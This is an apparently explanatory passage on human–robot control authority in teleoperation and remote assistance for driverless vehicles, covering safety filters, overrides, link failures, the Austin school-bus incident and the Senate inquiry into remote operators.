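The options can be compared by assigning a penalty to each bad outcome. In an example where all the numbers are invented, there are 1,000 occasions on which the operator isn't reacting to anything, and 25 of them are truly dangerous. The software detects 20 of the 25 dangers and raises 40 false alarms on the other 975 occasions. The operator responds in time to half of the correct warnings. The penalty is 100 units for a fall, 5 for an unnecessary takeover and 1 for an unnecessary warning.

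| | Warning | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 15 | 5 |
| Cost of falls | 1,500 | 500 |
| Cost of 40 false alarms | 40 | 200 |
| Total cost | 1,540 | 700 |
| Expected cost per occasion | 1.54 | 0.70 |

Takeover leads to less than half the loss that warnings do here, even with twice as many false alarms as correct ones. A warning would be the better choice only if the operator responded in time to more than 92 percent of correct warnings, or if an unnecessary takeover caused a loss of more than 26 units. An unnecessary takeover could be that harmful if the robot might stop under a collapsing ceiling. The five undetected dangers lead to falls either way, and the stairwell hidden behind the plastic would probably be one of them.

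Inagaki and Sheridan accept that the human is not in command during such a takeover, which conflicts with the usual principles of human-centred automation. Their argument is strongest for a short, simple action such as braking. Once the search robot has stopped at the edge, the operator has time to look at the picture, so the software no longer needs to act without permission. The argument therefore supports giving the software control authority for a few seconds, but not final authority over where the robot goes next.

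It also gives much less support to a switcher that takes over because the robot is progressing slowly. An operator who pauses to read a hazard sign isn't about to cause a fall, so a warning would risk little and might be enough.

### Surprise and repeated switching

Even a justified takeover can go badly if the operator doesn't realise it has happened. Jiang and Arkin point out that teams are prone to mistakes when one member hands over to another, and cite a hospital patient in Florida who had the wrong leg amputated after a miscommunicated handover. They warn that a poorly designed switch between operator and robot may reduce the operator's situation awareness and trust.

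In the Birmingham experiments, the software signalled each switch with an aircraft engine-failure alarm, a synthetic voice naming the new mode and a message on the screen. These signals would be hard to miss, but they didn't include the reason for the switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest adding it. A message such as "No progress for four seconds" would let an operator who had stopped to read a sign see at once that the software had switched by mistake.

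The software could also announce a switch beforehand and give the operator a chance to refuse. Jiang and Arkin describe an earlier proposal of this kind for robots in hazardous places. Chiou and colleagues suggest a negotiation in which the operator could decline to give up control mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. Negotiation suits disagreements about progress, where a few seconds don't matter, but at the stairwell it would use up the time the takeover was meant to save.

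Repeated switching needs a different remedy, because the operator may know what is happening and still be unable to stop it. The Birmingham switcher already waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could start another. That wait was too short to prevent the conflicts, which Chiou and colleagues think develop over several seconds. A longer wait would help the operator at the hazard sign, but it would also delay help for an operator who became distracted straight after taking control. At its top speed of 0.4 metres per second, the robot could travel four metres during a ten-second wait.

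Designers can instead decide in advance whose command prevails in a conflict. One system in Jiang and Arkin's survey lets both human and robot take the initiative at every stage of the mission, but gives it to the human whenever they conflict. On the search robot, this rule would end the loop at the plastic sheet as soon as the operator pressed the button. It would also let an operator who hadn't noticed the stairwell cancel the stop and drive over the edge. A designer could make an exception for dangers that leave the operator no time to respond, but the software would then decide when the exception applied and could be wrong.

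## Vetoes, overrides and safe stops

A designer can settle a conflict between operator and robot by granting one or more of these powers:

- A **veto** lets the robot block the operator's command.
- An **override** lets the operator cancel what the robot is doing, or force through a command that the robot has blocked.
- A **shared stop** lets either of them halt the robot without the other's consent.

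A shared stop is the easiest to agree on, because each party can prevent movement and neither can force it. The designer also has to decide who may restart the robot. If the search robot's operator can restart it at once, the software's stop only causes a delay. If the software has to agree to the restart, its stop is a veto. The requirements Mavridou and colleagues collected include one that allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts the robot from outside the workspace it shares with people.

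If the operator can override a robot's veto, the operator has final authority and the veto works like a strong warning. Without an override, the software has final authority over every command it classifies as dangerous.

### Safeguarded teleoperation

Safeguarded teleoperation, in which the robot suppresses hazardous commands, gives the software a veto. Krotkov, Simmons and colleagues developed it for vehicles on the Moon. *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers* (1996) reports their 10-kilometre field trial, in which the safeguards worked even with "malicious drivers". *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes safeguarding as a kind of shared control that gives the human a great deal of authority, which is true as long as the operator and the software agree about what is dangerous.

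When the operator and the robot disagree, it matters whether the operator can force a command the robot has rejected. Feng and colleagues leave this to each implementation, but they also describe the safety boundaries as "non-overridable". A system could have both overridable and non-overridable boundaries, so a buyer who reads only that a robot has "safeguarded teleoperation" can't tell whether its operator could override the robot and drive it through a plastic sheet.

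### The nearest safe command

The simplest safeguard rejects a dangerous command outright. A more refined one replaces it with the safe command closest to what the operator asked for:

**Choose u to minimise ½‖u − u_human‖², subject to G·u ≤ b**

Here u_human is the operator's command and u is the command the motors receive. The first part measures how much the software changes the command. Each row of G·u ≤ b is one safety limit, such as a maximum speed toward an object. If the operator's command meets every limit, the smallest possible change is zero, so the motors receive it unchanged.

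Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built such a filter for a humanoid robot that an operator controls through a virtual reality headset. The robot has to operate one of two neighbouring switches without touching the other. Before each attempt, the operator selects the target, and the software then keeps the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch. The spare distance is whatever remains beyond those 5 centimetres, and the filter lets it shrink by at most 35 percent in each step. At 50 steps a second, the limits work out as follows:

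| Spare distance | Fastest approach to the other switch |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 175 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 17.5 cm/s |
| 0 cm | No approach |

Suppose the tool has 1 centimetre to spare, and the operator commands it to move upward at 30 centimetres per second and toward the wrong switch at 40. If the tool can move freely in any direction, the nearest safe command keeps the full upward speed and only reduces the speed toward the switch, to 17.5 centimetres per second.

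One operator made 12 attempts on a real robot with unpowered switches. The operator worked the target switch in 10, and the other two failed because the arm couldn't reach. After each attempt at the target, the operator deliberately moved the tool toward the wrong switch, and the tool never touched it. Nobody tried the task on the real robot without the filter, so the tests show that the filter worked but not how many accidents it prevented.

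An operator can't get past this filter by pushing harder. If the operator keeps pushing at the boundary, the arm returns to its starting position and stays paused until the operator recalibrates it and gives an explicit command to resume. Liu and colleagues say their method keeps authority with the operator. The operator chooses the target and decides when to resume, but the software has final authority over movement toward the other switch. If the operator selected the wrong target, the filter would block movement toward the correct switch.

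The filter also froze the arm for 61 seconds in one attempt. The tool had moved past the edge of the protected zone, to a position where the software could not calculate the limits. Because the arm stayed still, the calculation kept failing until the operator requested a manual return. A system that can stop the arm therefore also needs a way to recover from the stop.

Safety limits can cover more than distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a learned filter stopped a remote operator from sharply pulling up an open bag of sweets by its base, which would have spilled them. When the operator moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement.

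Replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one is not always the safest choice, because it can leave the robot right beside the hazard. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares this approach with retreating and with holding still. Retreating produced hazard rates 9 to 14 percentage points lower than one nearest-command method, while holding still hurt task performance most. However, the filter was correcting a learned program, and a person might back away without help.

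### A speed cap near a wall

For a robot driving straight at a wall, the same idea reduces to a speed cap. A robot that brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed *v*. If the wall is at distance *d* and the robot must stop a set margin before it, the highest safe speed is:

**v_max = √(2a(d − margin))**

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses this relation for cars, with the available braking distance in place of *d* − margin. Suppose the search robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and must stop 20 centimetres from the wall:

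| Distance to the wall | Speed cap |
|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.26 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 m/s |

An operator who asks for 1 metre per second notices no intervention until the robot is 70 centimetres from a wall. The robot then slows down, however hard the operator pushes the joypad, and stops 20 centimetres from the wall. It does the same if the laser wrongly registers a plastic sheet as a wall.

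The formula assumes that the robot brakes immediately and the wall stays still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives stricter limits that account for the time between the controller's checks and how much the robot could speed up during it. With moving obstacles, the highest safe speed can fall to zero, for example if the obstacles are too fast or the brakes too weak.

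### How delay shifts authority to the robot

A remote operator needs more room to stop than the formula allows. The picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the stop command has to travel back, all while the robot keeps moving. If these delays add up to *L* seconds, the stopping distance is:

**Stopping distance = v × L + v²/(2a)**

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same sum for an air taxi's onboard computer. For reaction times, *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) assumes that a machine needs 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, about half as long as an attentive driver and a third as long as an inattentive one. With the slower machine time and a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, the search robot would travel this far from 1 metre per second:

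| Who triggers the stop | Transmission | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's software | 0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Attentive operator | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Inattentive operator | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.6 m |

If a hazard appears between 1.0 and 2.1 metres ahead, only the software can stop the robot in time. Even if the rules give the operator final authority, in practice the software decides whether the robot stops.

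Driving more slowly gives the operator some of that authority back. With 1 metre available for stopping, the software could safely drive at 1 metre per second and an attentive operator at about 0.54. Volunteers whom Chen and colleagues tested with delayed controls seem to have made a similar adjustment, deliberately slowing down to be more precise.

A faster network removes only part of the delay in remote driving. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested remote driving over a 5G mobile network and found that steering could lag by up to 750 milliseconds, largely because of the vehicle's own steering system. It concluded that the remote-driving system was safe below 20 kilometres per hour. Even at that speed, the car travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds.

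Control may also get worse suddenly instead of gradually. In 180 simulated runs, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that lane keeping worked well with up to 150 milliseconds of video delay, but the share of completed runs fell sharply between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Software steered in these runs, so the threshold for a person may be different.

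Braking is a good candidate for the robot to handle. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9 percent of the remote drivers surveyed called braking challenging, partly because they could not feel the car slow down and had trouble judging distance and speed. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) argues for leaving speed and braking to the vehicle while the remote operator guides its route.

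### When the link fails

A plan for a failed link must first set how long the robot waits without a signal before treating the link as failed. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre during a half-second wait, but one that stops at every brief interruption may make little progress.

Stopping at once when the link is lost can cause an accident on a public road, though it may be the right plan in an empty corridor. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link and brakes while a human driver follows close behind. They used about 186,000 starting situations based on recorded traffic on an urban road. Substantial immediate braking led to high collision rates. The driver behind can't anticipate the stop because a lost connection is invisible from outside, unlike a red light or a child in the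 road. The simulation shows that such crashes are plausible, but not how often they would happen in real traffic.

Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but the car travels further with nobody in control. One proposed remedy is a *free corridor*, in which the operator's screen shows the path the car would take if the link failed, and the operator has to keep that path clear. A long corridor may force the operator to drive very slowly, while a short one requires hard braking. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

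Losing the link is more dangerous because remote operators often take over where automation is weakest. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator. If the link fails halfway through, the operator can no longer drive, and the car is somewhere its software wasn't designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can stop it with minimal risk. This makes more sense than relying on the link never to fail, though it would rule out some of the places where people most want a remote operator.

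They also distinguish being stopped from being safe. A car stopped in a fast lane may have reached the condition its designers intended and still be in serious danger.

Robots away from traffic have other choices:

- **Finish the current task.** In *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), a mining robot lost its Wi-Fi after receiving an instruction to position its legs. It finished the movement and reported back when the connection returned.
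- **Go back toward a signal.** The exploring robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) can work without a connection for a while, then interrupt their exploration and move to an area with strong communication.

Finishing a task suits a short action that somebody has already approved, but it would be a poor plan for opening a valve, because new information might make the operator want to stop. For the search robot, retracing the route it has just driven is probably safer than continuing, provided nothing has fallen behind it.

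When the link returns, the robot should also ignore old commands. An instruction to drive forward that was sensible ten seconds ago may be dangerous now. Liu and colleagues guard against a similar problem by discarding the operator's last hand position after an automatic return, so the arm doesn't jump toward it when the operator resumes.

### Who does what after a failure

The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected divide the handling of failures into stages. Applied to a search robot whose laser becomes unreliable, the division looks like this:

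| Stage | Who leads | On the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure and stabilise | Robot | Notices inconsistent readings and stops |
| Choose the response | Usually the human | Decides whether to continue by video or turn back |
| Carry it out | Both | The operator steers while the software limits the speed |

This division depends on what the robot tells the operator. Mavridou and colleagues note that a robot should report the type and severity of an error instead of a generic failure. An operator who sees "laser unreliable, map may be wrong" would know not to trust the map, while one who sees "navigation error" might restart the robot and repeat the mistake.

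Some writers treat human override as the last layer of control when automated safeguards fail. Overriding a remote robot requires a working link. If the link fails and nobody is close enough to reach the robot, it has to choose a response as well as stabilise itself. Designers should therefore let the operator choose the response in advance, perhaps by selecting "wait" or "return" before each mission.

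### Hard and soft limits

A **hard limit** is one the human cannot exceed. A **soft limit** resists but yields if the human insists, usually by pushing harder.

The best-known examples are in airliners, where flight-envelope protection keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus A320 do not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn when the bank angle exceeds about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome the resistance.

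A hard limit lets a pilot react without judging where the limit is. If the ground suddenly appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. A hard limit also protects against panic, confusion and malice, which is presumably why the lunar safeguards could cope with malicious drivers. A soft limit is better when exceeding it would do less harm than obeying it. A pilot might accept damage to the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain, and a rescuer might accept damage to a robot to reach a victim.

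A hard limit is also only as reliable as the information it uses. Airbus aircraft lose some protections after certain sensor or computer failures, because a computer with bad data could block a movement needed to save the aircraft. That precaution would not help the search robot at the plastic sheet, because none of its sensors has failed.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, compared hard and soft limits on a simulated robot arm. The soft limit was a penalty that the software weighed against following the commanded path, so it did not depend on how hard a person pushed. The hard limit reduced the time the arm spent in contact with obstacles but did not prevent every collision, because the software checked the movement in steps and used approximations. The hard limit also made the arm's motion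 jerkier.

Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality. Some preferred no assistance or obstacle protection, while others preferred blended control with the hard limit. The differences in their ratings were not statistically significant. The study therefore gives some evidence that hard limits reduce contact, but little evidence about whether operators accept them.

Soft limits are harder to build for remote robots than for aircraft. A pilot feels the resistance immediately, but a remote operator feels it 600 milliseconds after pushing if the delay is 300 milliseconds each way. By then the operator may have pushed past the limit without meaning to. A separate confirmation, such as holding down a button, would show more clearly that the operator intends to override the limit.

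The designer can also lower the speed during an override. If the search robot's operator confirms that the "wall" is plastic, the software could let the robot push forward at 10 centimetres per second. At that speed, an attentive operator can stop it within about 17 centimetres, instead of 2.1 metres at full speed. The software could still prevent the operator from overriding the limit on driving over an edge, so the robot would stop if a sensor aimed at the floor detected the stairwell behind the sheet. The operator would then have final authority over apparent walls but not over drops.

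## When the robot asks a remote person to decide

At the plastic sheet, the search robot could also ask for help. It would keep control of its wheels, send the operator a picture and wait to hear whether it may drive through. The software would decide everything except that answer, including when to ask. Robotaxi companies use a similar arrangement on public roads. In January 2026, a remote worker gave one of their cars a wrong answer, and it drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

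### Collaborative control

In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed a form of teleoperation in which the human is not always "in charge". The robot works as a peer and makes requests of the human. The design treats the human as a limited and imprecise source of information, like any other noisy part of the system.

They built a version with small wheeled robots and a handheld computer, which Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, tested on eight volunteers. A question goes through five stages:

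1. **Trigger.** A safeguard stops the robot, for example because the temperature is high or a motor has stalled, or the robot reaches a gap that looks too tight.
2. **Selection.** If several questions arise at once, the software picks the most urgent.
3. **Delivery.** An indicator blinks on the operator's screen. The operator has to notice it, tap it and enter an answer, and can't drive while doing so.
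4. **Answer.** The question "Can I drive through?" comes with a camera picture and needs a yes or no. A question about temperature asks for a new safety limit.
5. **No answer.** Some questions expire, and the robot keeps them in a log. If a safeguard has stopped the robot, it may refuse to move until the operator responds.

A robot could also act on its own if nobody replies. In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), one operator used two robots to guard a room. When a robot detected movement, it sent the operator a picture, asked whether this was an intruder and offered to follow him. Fong and colleagues suggest that, without a reply, the sensible choice might be to follow the person until the operator says to stop. A slow reply would then change the operator's authority from approval to something like a veto.

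The method suits decisions that can wait. In a doctoral thesis on the same system, Fong (2001) notes that the method does not require time-critical responses from the human. The search robot could ask about the plastic sheet, but it would have to stop at the stairwell before asking.

The volunteers answered the same questions very differently. When the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature, one person raised the limit only slightly. Another set it very high to avoid further interruptions, which largely disabled the safeguard. A third got tired of the questions and ignored them until the robot would not move. Two people discovered that they could steer the robot toward a narrow gap, wait for it to ask whether it could drive through, and say yes. The others never got the robot through tight passages.

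One volunteer complained that the robot "seems to decide how to use me". Fong and colleagues respond that the robot controls the dialogue only when it is unable to function, but they concede this can be a matter of opinion. They watched and interviewed eight people and did not measure performance, so the study identifies possible problems but cannot establish how often they occur.

Another volunteer wanted to know what the robot would drive through. Fong and colleagues suggest marking the obstacle or the intended route on the picture. This would help at the plastic sheet, where an operator who answers "yes" is judging only the plastic, but the robot would treat the answer as permission to drive on, even though nobody has checked the floor behind the sheet.

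### Remote assistance and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle's software does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, and six other companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey:

| Company | What the remote person can do | If nobody answers or the link fails |
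|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Not described |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car comes to a safe state |
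| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or, as a last resort, drive it | Not described |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The car finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself |

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff can drive the car remotely. They can take control only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

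Markey's office found that all seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, so by their account the software can overrule the remote person. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

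A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, without a crash.

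Waymo's description of its system makes it possible to work out who had authority at each step:

| Step | Who decided | What the other party could do |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops for the bus | Software | The agent was not yet involved |
| The car asks about the signals | Software | The agent could answer the question |
| The agent answers "No" | Agent | The software could reject the answer |
| The car passes the bus | Software, after the agent's answer | The agent was not there to monitor the car |

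Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote human agents as giving advice that the software can use or reject. If that is right, the software has final authority at every step.

The agent's answer may well have determined what the car did, since the car waited, received it and drove on. But Waymo told Markey that its cars sometimes send questions when they could confidently proceed anyway, and that they resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether this car would have stayed put without an answer. If so, the agent was in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, but if the car would soon have moved off by itself, the agent only missed a chance to correct it.

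The software's veto is also much weaker here than in the example of the cyclist. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse if something is in the way. But if it can't tell whether a bus has active signals and asks a person, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, because that answer may not conflict with anything it has detected.

The agent had little power to undo the mistake. According to Waymo, agents don't monitor vehicles, and they return to a general pool after each request, usually within seconds. So "advice, not control" fairly describes who moves the car, but it understates how much can depend on the advice.

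In early September 2026, the NTSB's page on the investigation still described its information as preliminary and gave no probable cause.

Remote agents are probably not the whole problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update software that could make them pass school buses after slowing or stopping. The January incident happened after that update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a further inquiry on 9 November into whether the update had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported completing the fix.

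### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. His office published its findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

**Staffing and location.** Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The other six companies use only US staff, and none said in its letter how many. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo responds that it trains them in local road rules, and that only its US team handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with a collision.

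**Delay.** The companies gave these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

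Markey's office considers the longer delays dangerous and criticises Waymo for adding to them by using agents abroad. But its evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous comes from remote driving, and it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little if the agent takes several seconds to look at the picture and answer. The agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain that mistake.

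None of the companies revealed how often its vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests means little because the cars resolve most of them alone. That objection to the figure is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and no company answered that either. Motional came closest to giving a trend, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. These percentages show that the reasons for requests have changed, but not whether the cars ask less often.

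Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, withheld its answer as confidential.

The inquiry's conclusions are less useful than the letters because it relied on what the companies chose to say and Markey was openly critical of them. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, which could give remote staff new legal duties.

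### Orders from people outside the team

Remote assistance starts when the vehicle sends a question to a remote person. But a police officer can order traffic through a red light without any request from the vehicle, and drivers may be legally required to obey.

Waymo recalled its robotaxis again on 20 November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic. The remedy is a software update. California had already barred Waymo from its freeways that month, and Waymo had suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a related incident on a California freeway, where highway patrol cars were weaving across the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to drive past them, and the patrol had to hold it back.

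A veto or an override doesn't help here, because the officer has no button to press. The vehicle must first recognise that somebody is giving an order. If it doesn't, it might not contact a remote agent, who could probably have explained what the patrol car was doing.

The vehicle also has to decide whether the person has the right to give orders. Hogan asks what should happen if someone who isn't a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. A robot would be easy to misuse if it obeyed every gesture, but it might obstruct the police if it obeyed only its operator.

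The search robot could face the same problem if a firefighter in the corridor held up a hand to stop it. Hughes and Habli found no studies of human-AI teams with a leader outside the team, and the firefighter might not be a leader. A designer could let anyone stop the robot but let only the operator send it forward. That rule would be safer than obeying every gesture, although an unnecessary stop can also do harm. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

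### How many robots one person can serve

If robots need help only occasionally, one person can look after several. A common estimate of how many is called the fan-out:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to the robot before it can be left alone again.

Suppose an operator takes 15 seconds to choose a destination for a search robot, which can then drive for 60 seconds. While the first robot drives, the operator has time to serve four others, so the fan-out, counting the first robot, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

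With other invented but plausible numbers, the estimate changes a great deal:

| Arrangement | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with a joypad | 0 s | 15 s | 1 |
| Clicking destinations | 60 s | 15 s | 5 |
| The same, plus 10 s to work out where each robot is | 60 s | 25 s | 3.4 |
| Answering questions from a robot that rarely asks | 600 s | 20 s | 31 |

The third row matters because an operator who returns to a robot has to understand its situation again. Fong and colleagues warn that this can take significant time when the surroundings are changing. A clear question with a marked picture therefore shortens the interaction and makes a wrong answer less likely.

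Neglect time depends on both the robot and how much decline in effectiveness the designer will accept. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since it last had attention. The curve for a robot that a person drives directly drops almost at once. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat, but its best performance is lower. Most robots fall between these two.

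Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If each request took an agent 10 seconds, a fan-out of 43 would require every car to operate without help for 42 × 10 = 420 seconds, or seven minutes, between requests. The cars may request help far less often, and many may be parked, so the ratio can't replace the numbers Waymo withheld.

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If 43 cars requested help from the same agent at once, the last would wait seven minutes before the agent looked at its request. A power cut that darkens the traffic lights could cause many requests at once. School Bus Fleet reported that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco, but not whether the cars were waiting for agents. A company that plans its staffing around average demand would have too few agents in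 such an emergency.

### Two people deciding together

Some questions may be important enough for the robot to ask two people. If they disagree, a simple rule is to accept the more confident person's answer.

Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, tested this rule in an online experiment with 100 people, who each completed 100 trials. In each trial, the participant steered two identical-looking simulated robots, for six seconds each, toward a narrow gap. One robot responded after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants said which robot was more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The delays became harder to tell apart when a participant did well and easier when they made a mistake.

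After excluding people who were often wrong or almost always gave the same confidence rating, Nguyen and colleagues had 80 participants. They used a computer to form all 3,160 possible pairs and looked at trials with the same delays in which the two members chose different robots. Across all pairs, the more confident answer was right significantly more often than the answer of the pair's better performer.

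The rule didn't help every pair:

- It worked best when the two people were about equally good. If their success rates differed by more than 8 percentage points, following the better person was more accurate.
- It also did worse than the better person when both were poor at judging their own accuracy.
- It helped when at least one of them was good at judging it.

The second result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that novices were about as confident as experienced operators. A team would need to check how well its members' confidence matches their accuracy before relying on the rule.

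The 3,160 pairs are weaker evidence than 3,160 independent pairs would be, because each person belongs to 79 of them. The members of a pair also never met. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in a real team, status and how competent people seem could affect the decision. A junior operator might claim less confidence when disagreeing with a senior one.

For the school bus, the confidence rule would probably be the wrong choice, because one mistake is much worse than the other. A wrong "yes" makes the car wait for a bus that has no active signals, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. It would be safer to let the car pass only if both agents say "no", however confident either is. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only once in 10,000. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, though, since both would be looking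 at the same picture.

Getting a second opinion on every question would also roughly halve the number of cars each agent could serve. The car could instead request a second opinion only when its cameras appear to show flashing lights but the first agent says the lights are not flashing.

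## Effects on performance, workload and trust

Letting a robot drive itself frees its operator to do something else, such as look after a second robot. While the robot works properly, the team usually gets more done and the operator tends to have less work. If the robot fails, the operator may have to take over a machine they haven't been watching. There is much stronger evidence that autonomy improves routine performance than that it worsens recovery from failures.

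### Why recovery gets harder

Suppose the search robot is driving itself to a point its operator clicked. The operator spends a minute marking hazards on a floor plan, and during that minute the robot's laser fails. Before taking over with the joypad, the operator has to work out where the robot is, which way it is facing and whether the map is still right. An operator who had been driving all along would already know most of this.

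The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, describes several reasons people have trouble taking over from automation. Automation frees people's attention, so they direct it elsewhere. People who rarely do a task by hand also lose the skill. The review's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

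This can cancel some of the benefit of a more reliable robot. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on a mission, *B* the time it saves when it works, and *C* the extra time it costs when it fails, compared with an operator who was driving anyway. Automation saves time on average if:

**(1 − p) × B > p × C**

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a robot saves 4 minutes on each mission when it works and loses 16 when it fails. If it fails on 20 percent of missions, the average saving is zero. Halving the failure rate to 10 percent would raise the average saving to 2 minutes per mission. But if operators who now seldom see a failure lose 36 minutes to each one instead of 16, the average saving returns to zero. Time lost is also a poor measure of serious failures, such as the robot falling down a stairwell.

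### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The National Academies' review calls this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. It takes the term from a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or also took on later ones, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

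For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. They then averaged the results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 |
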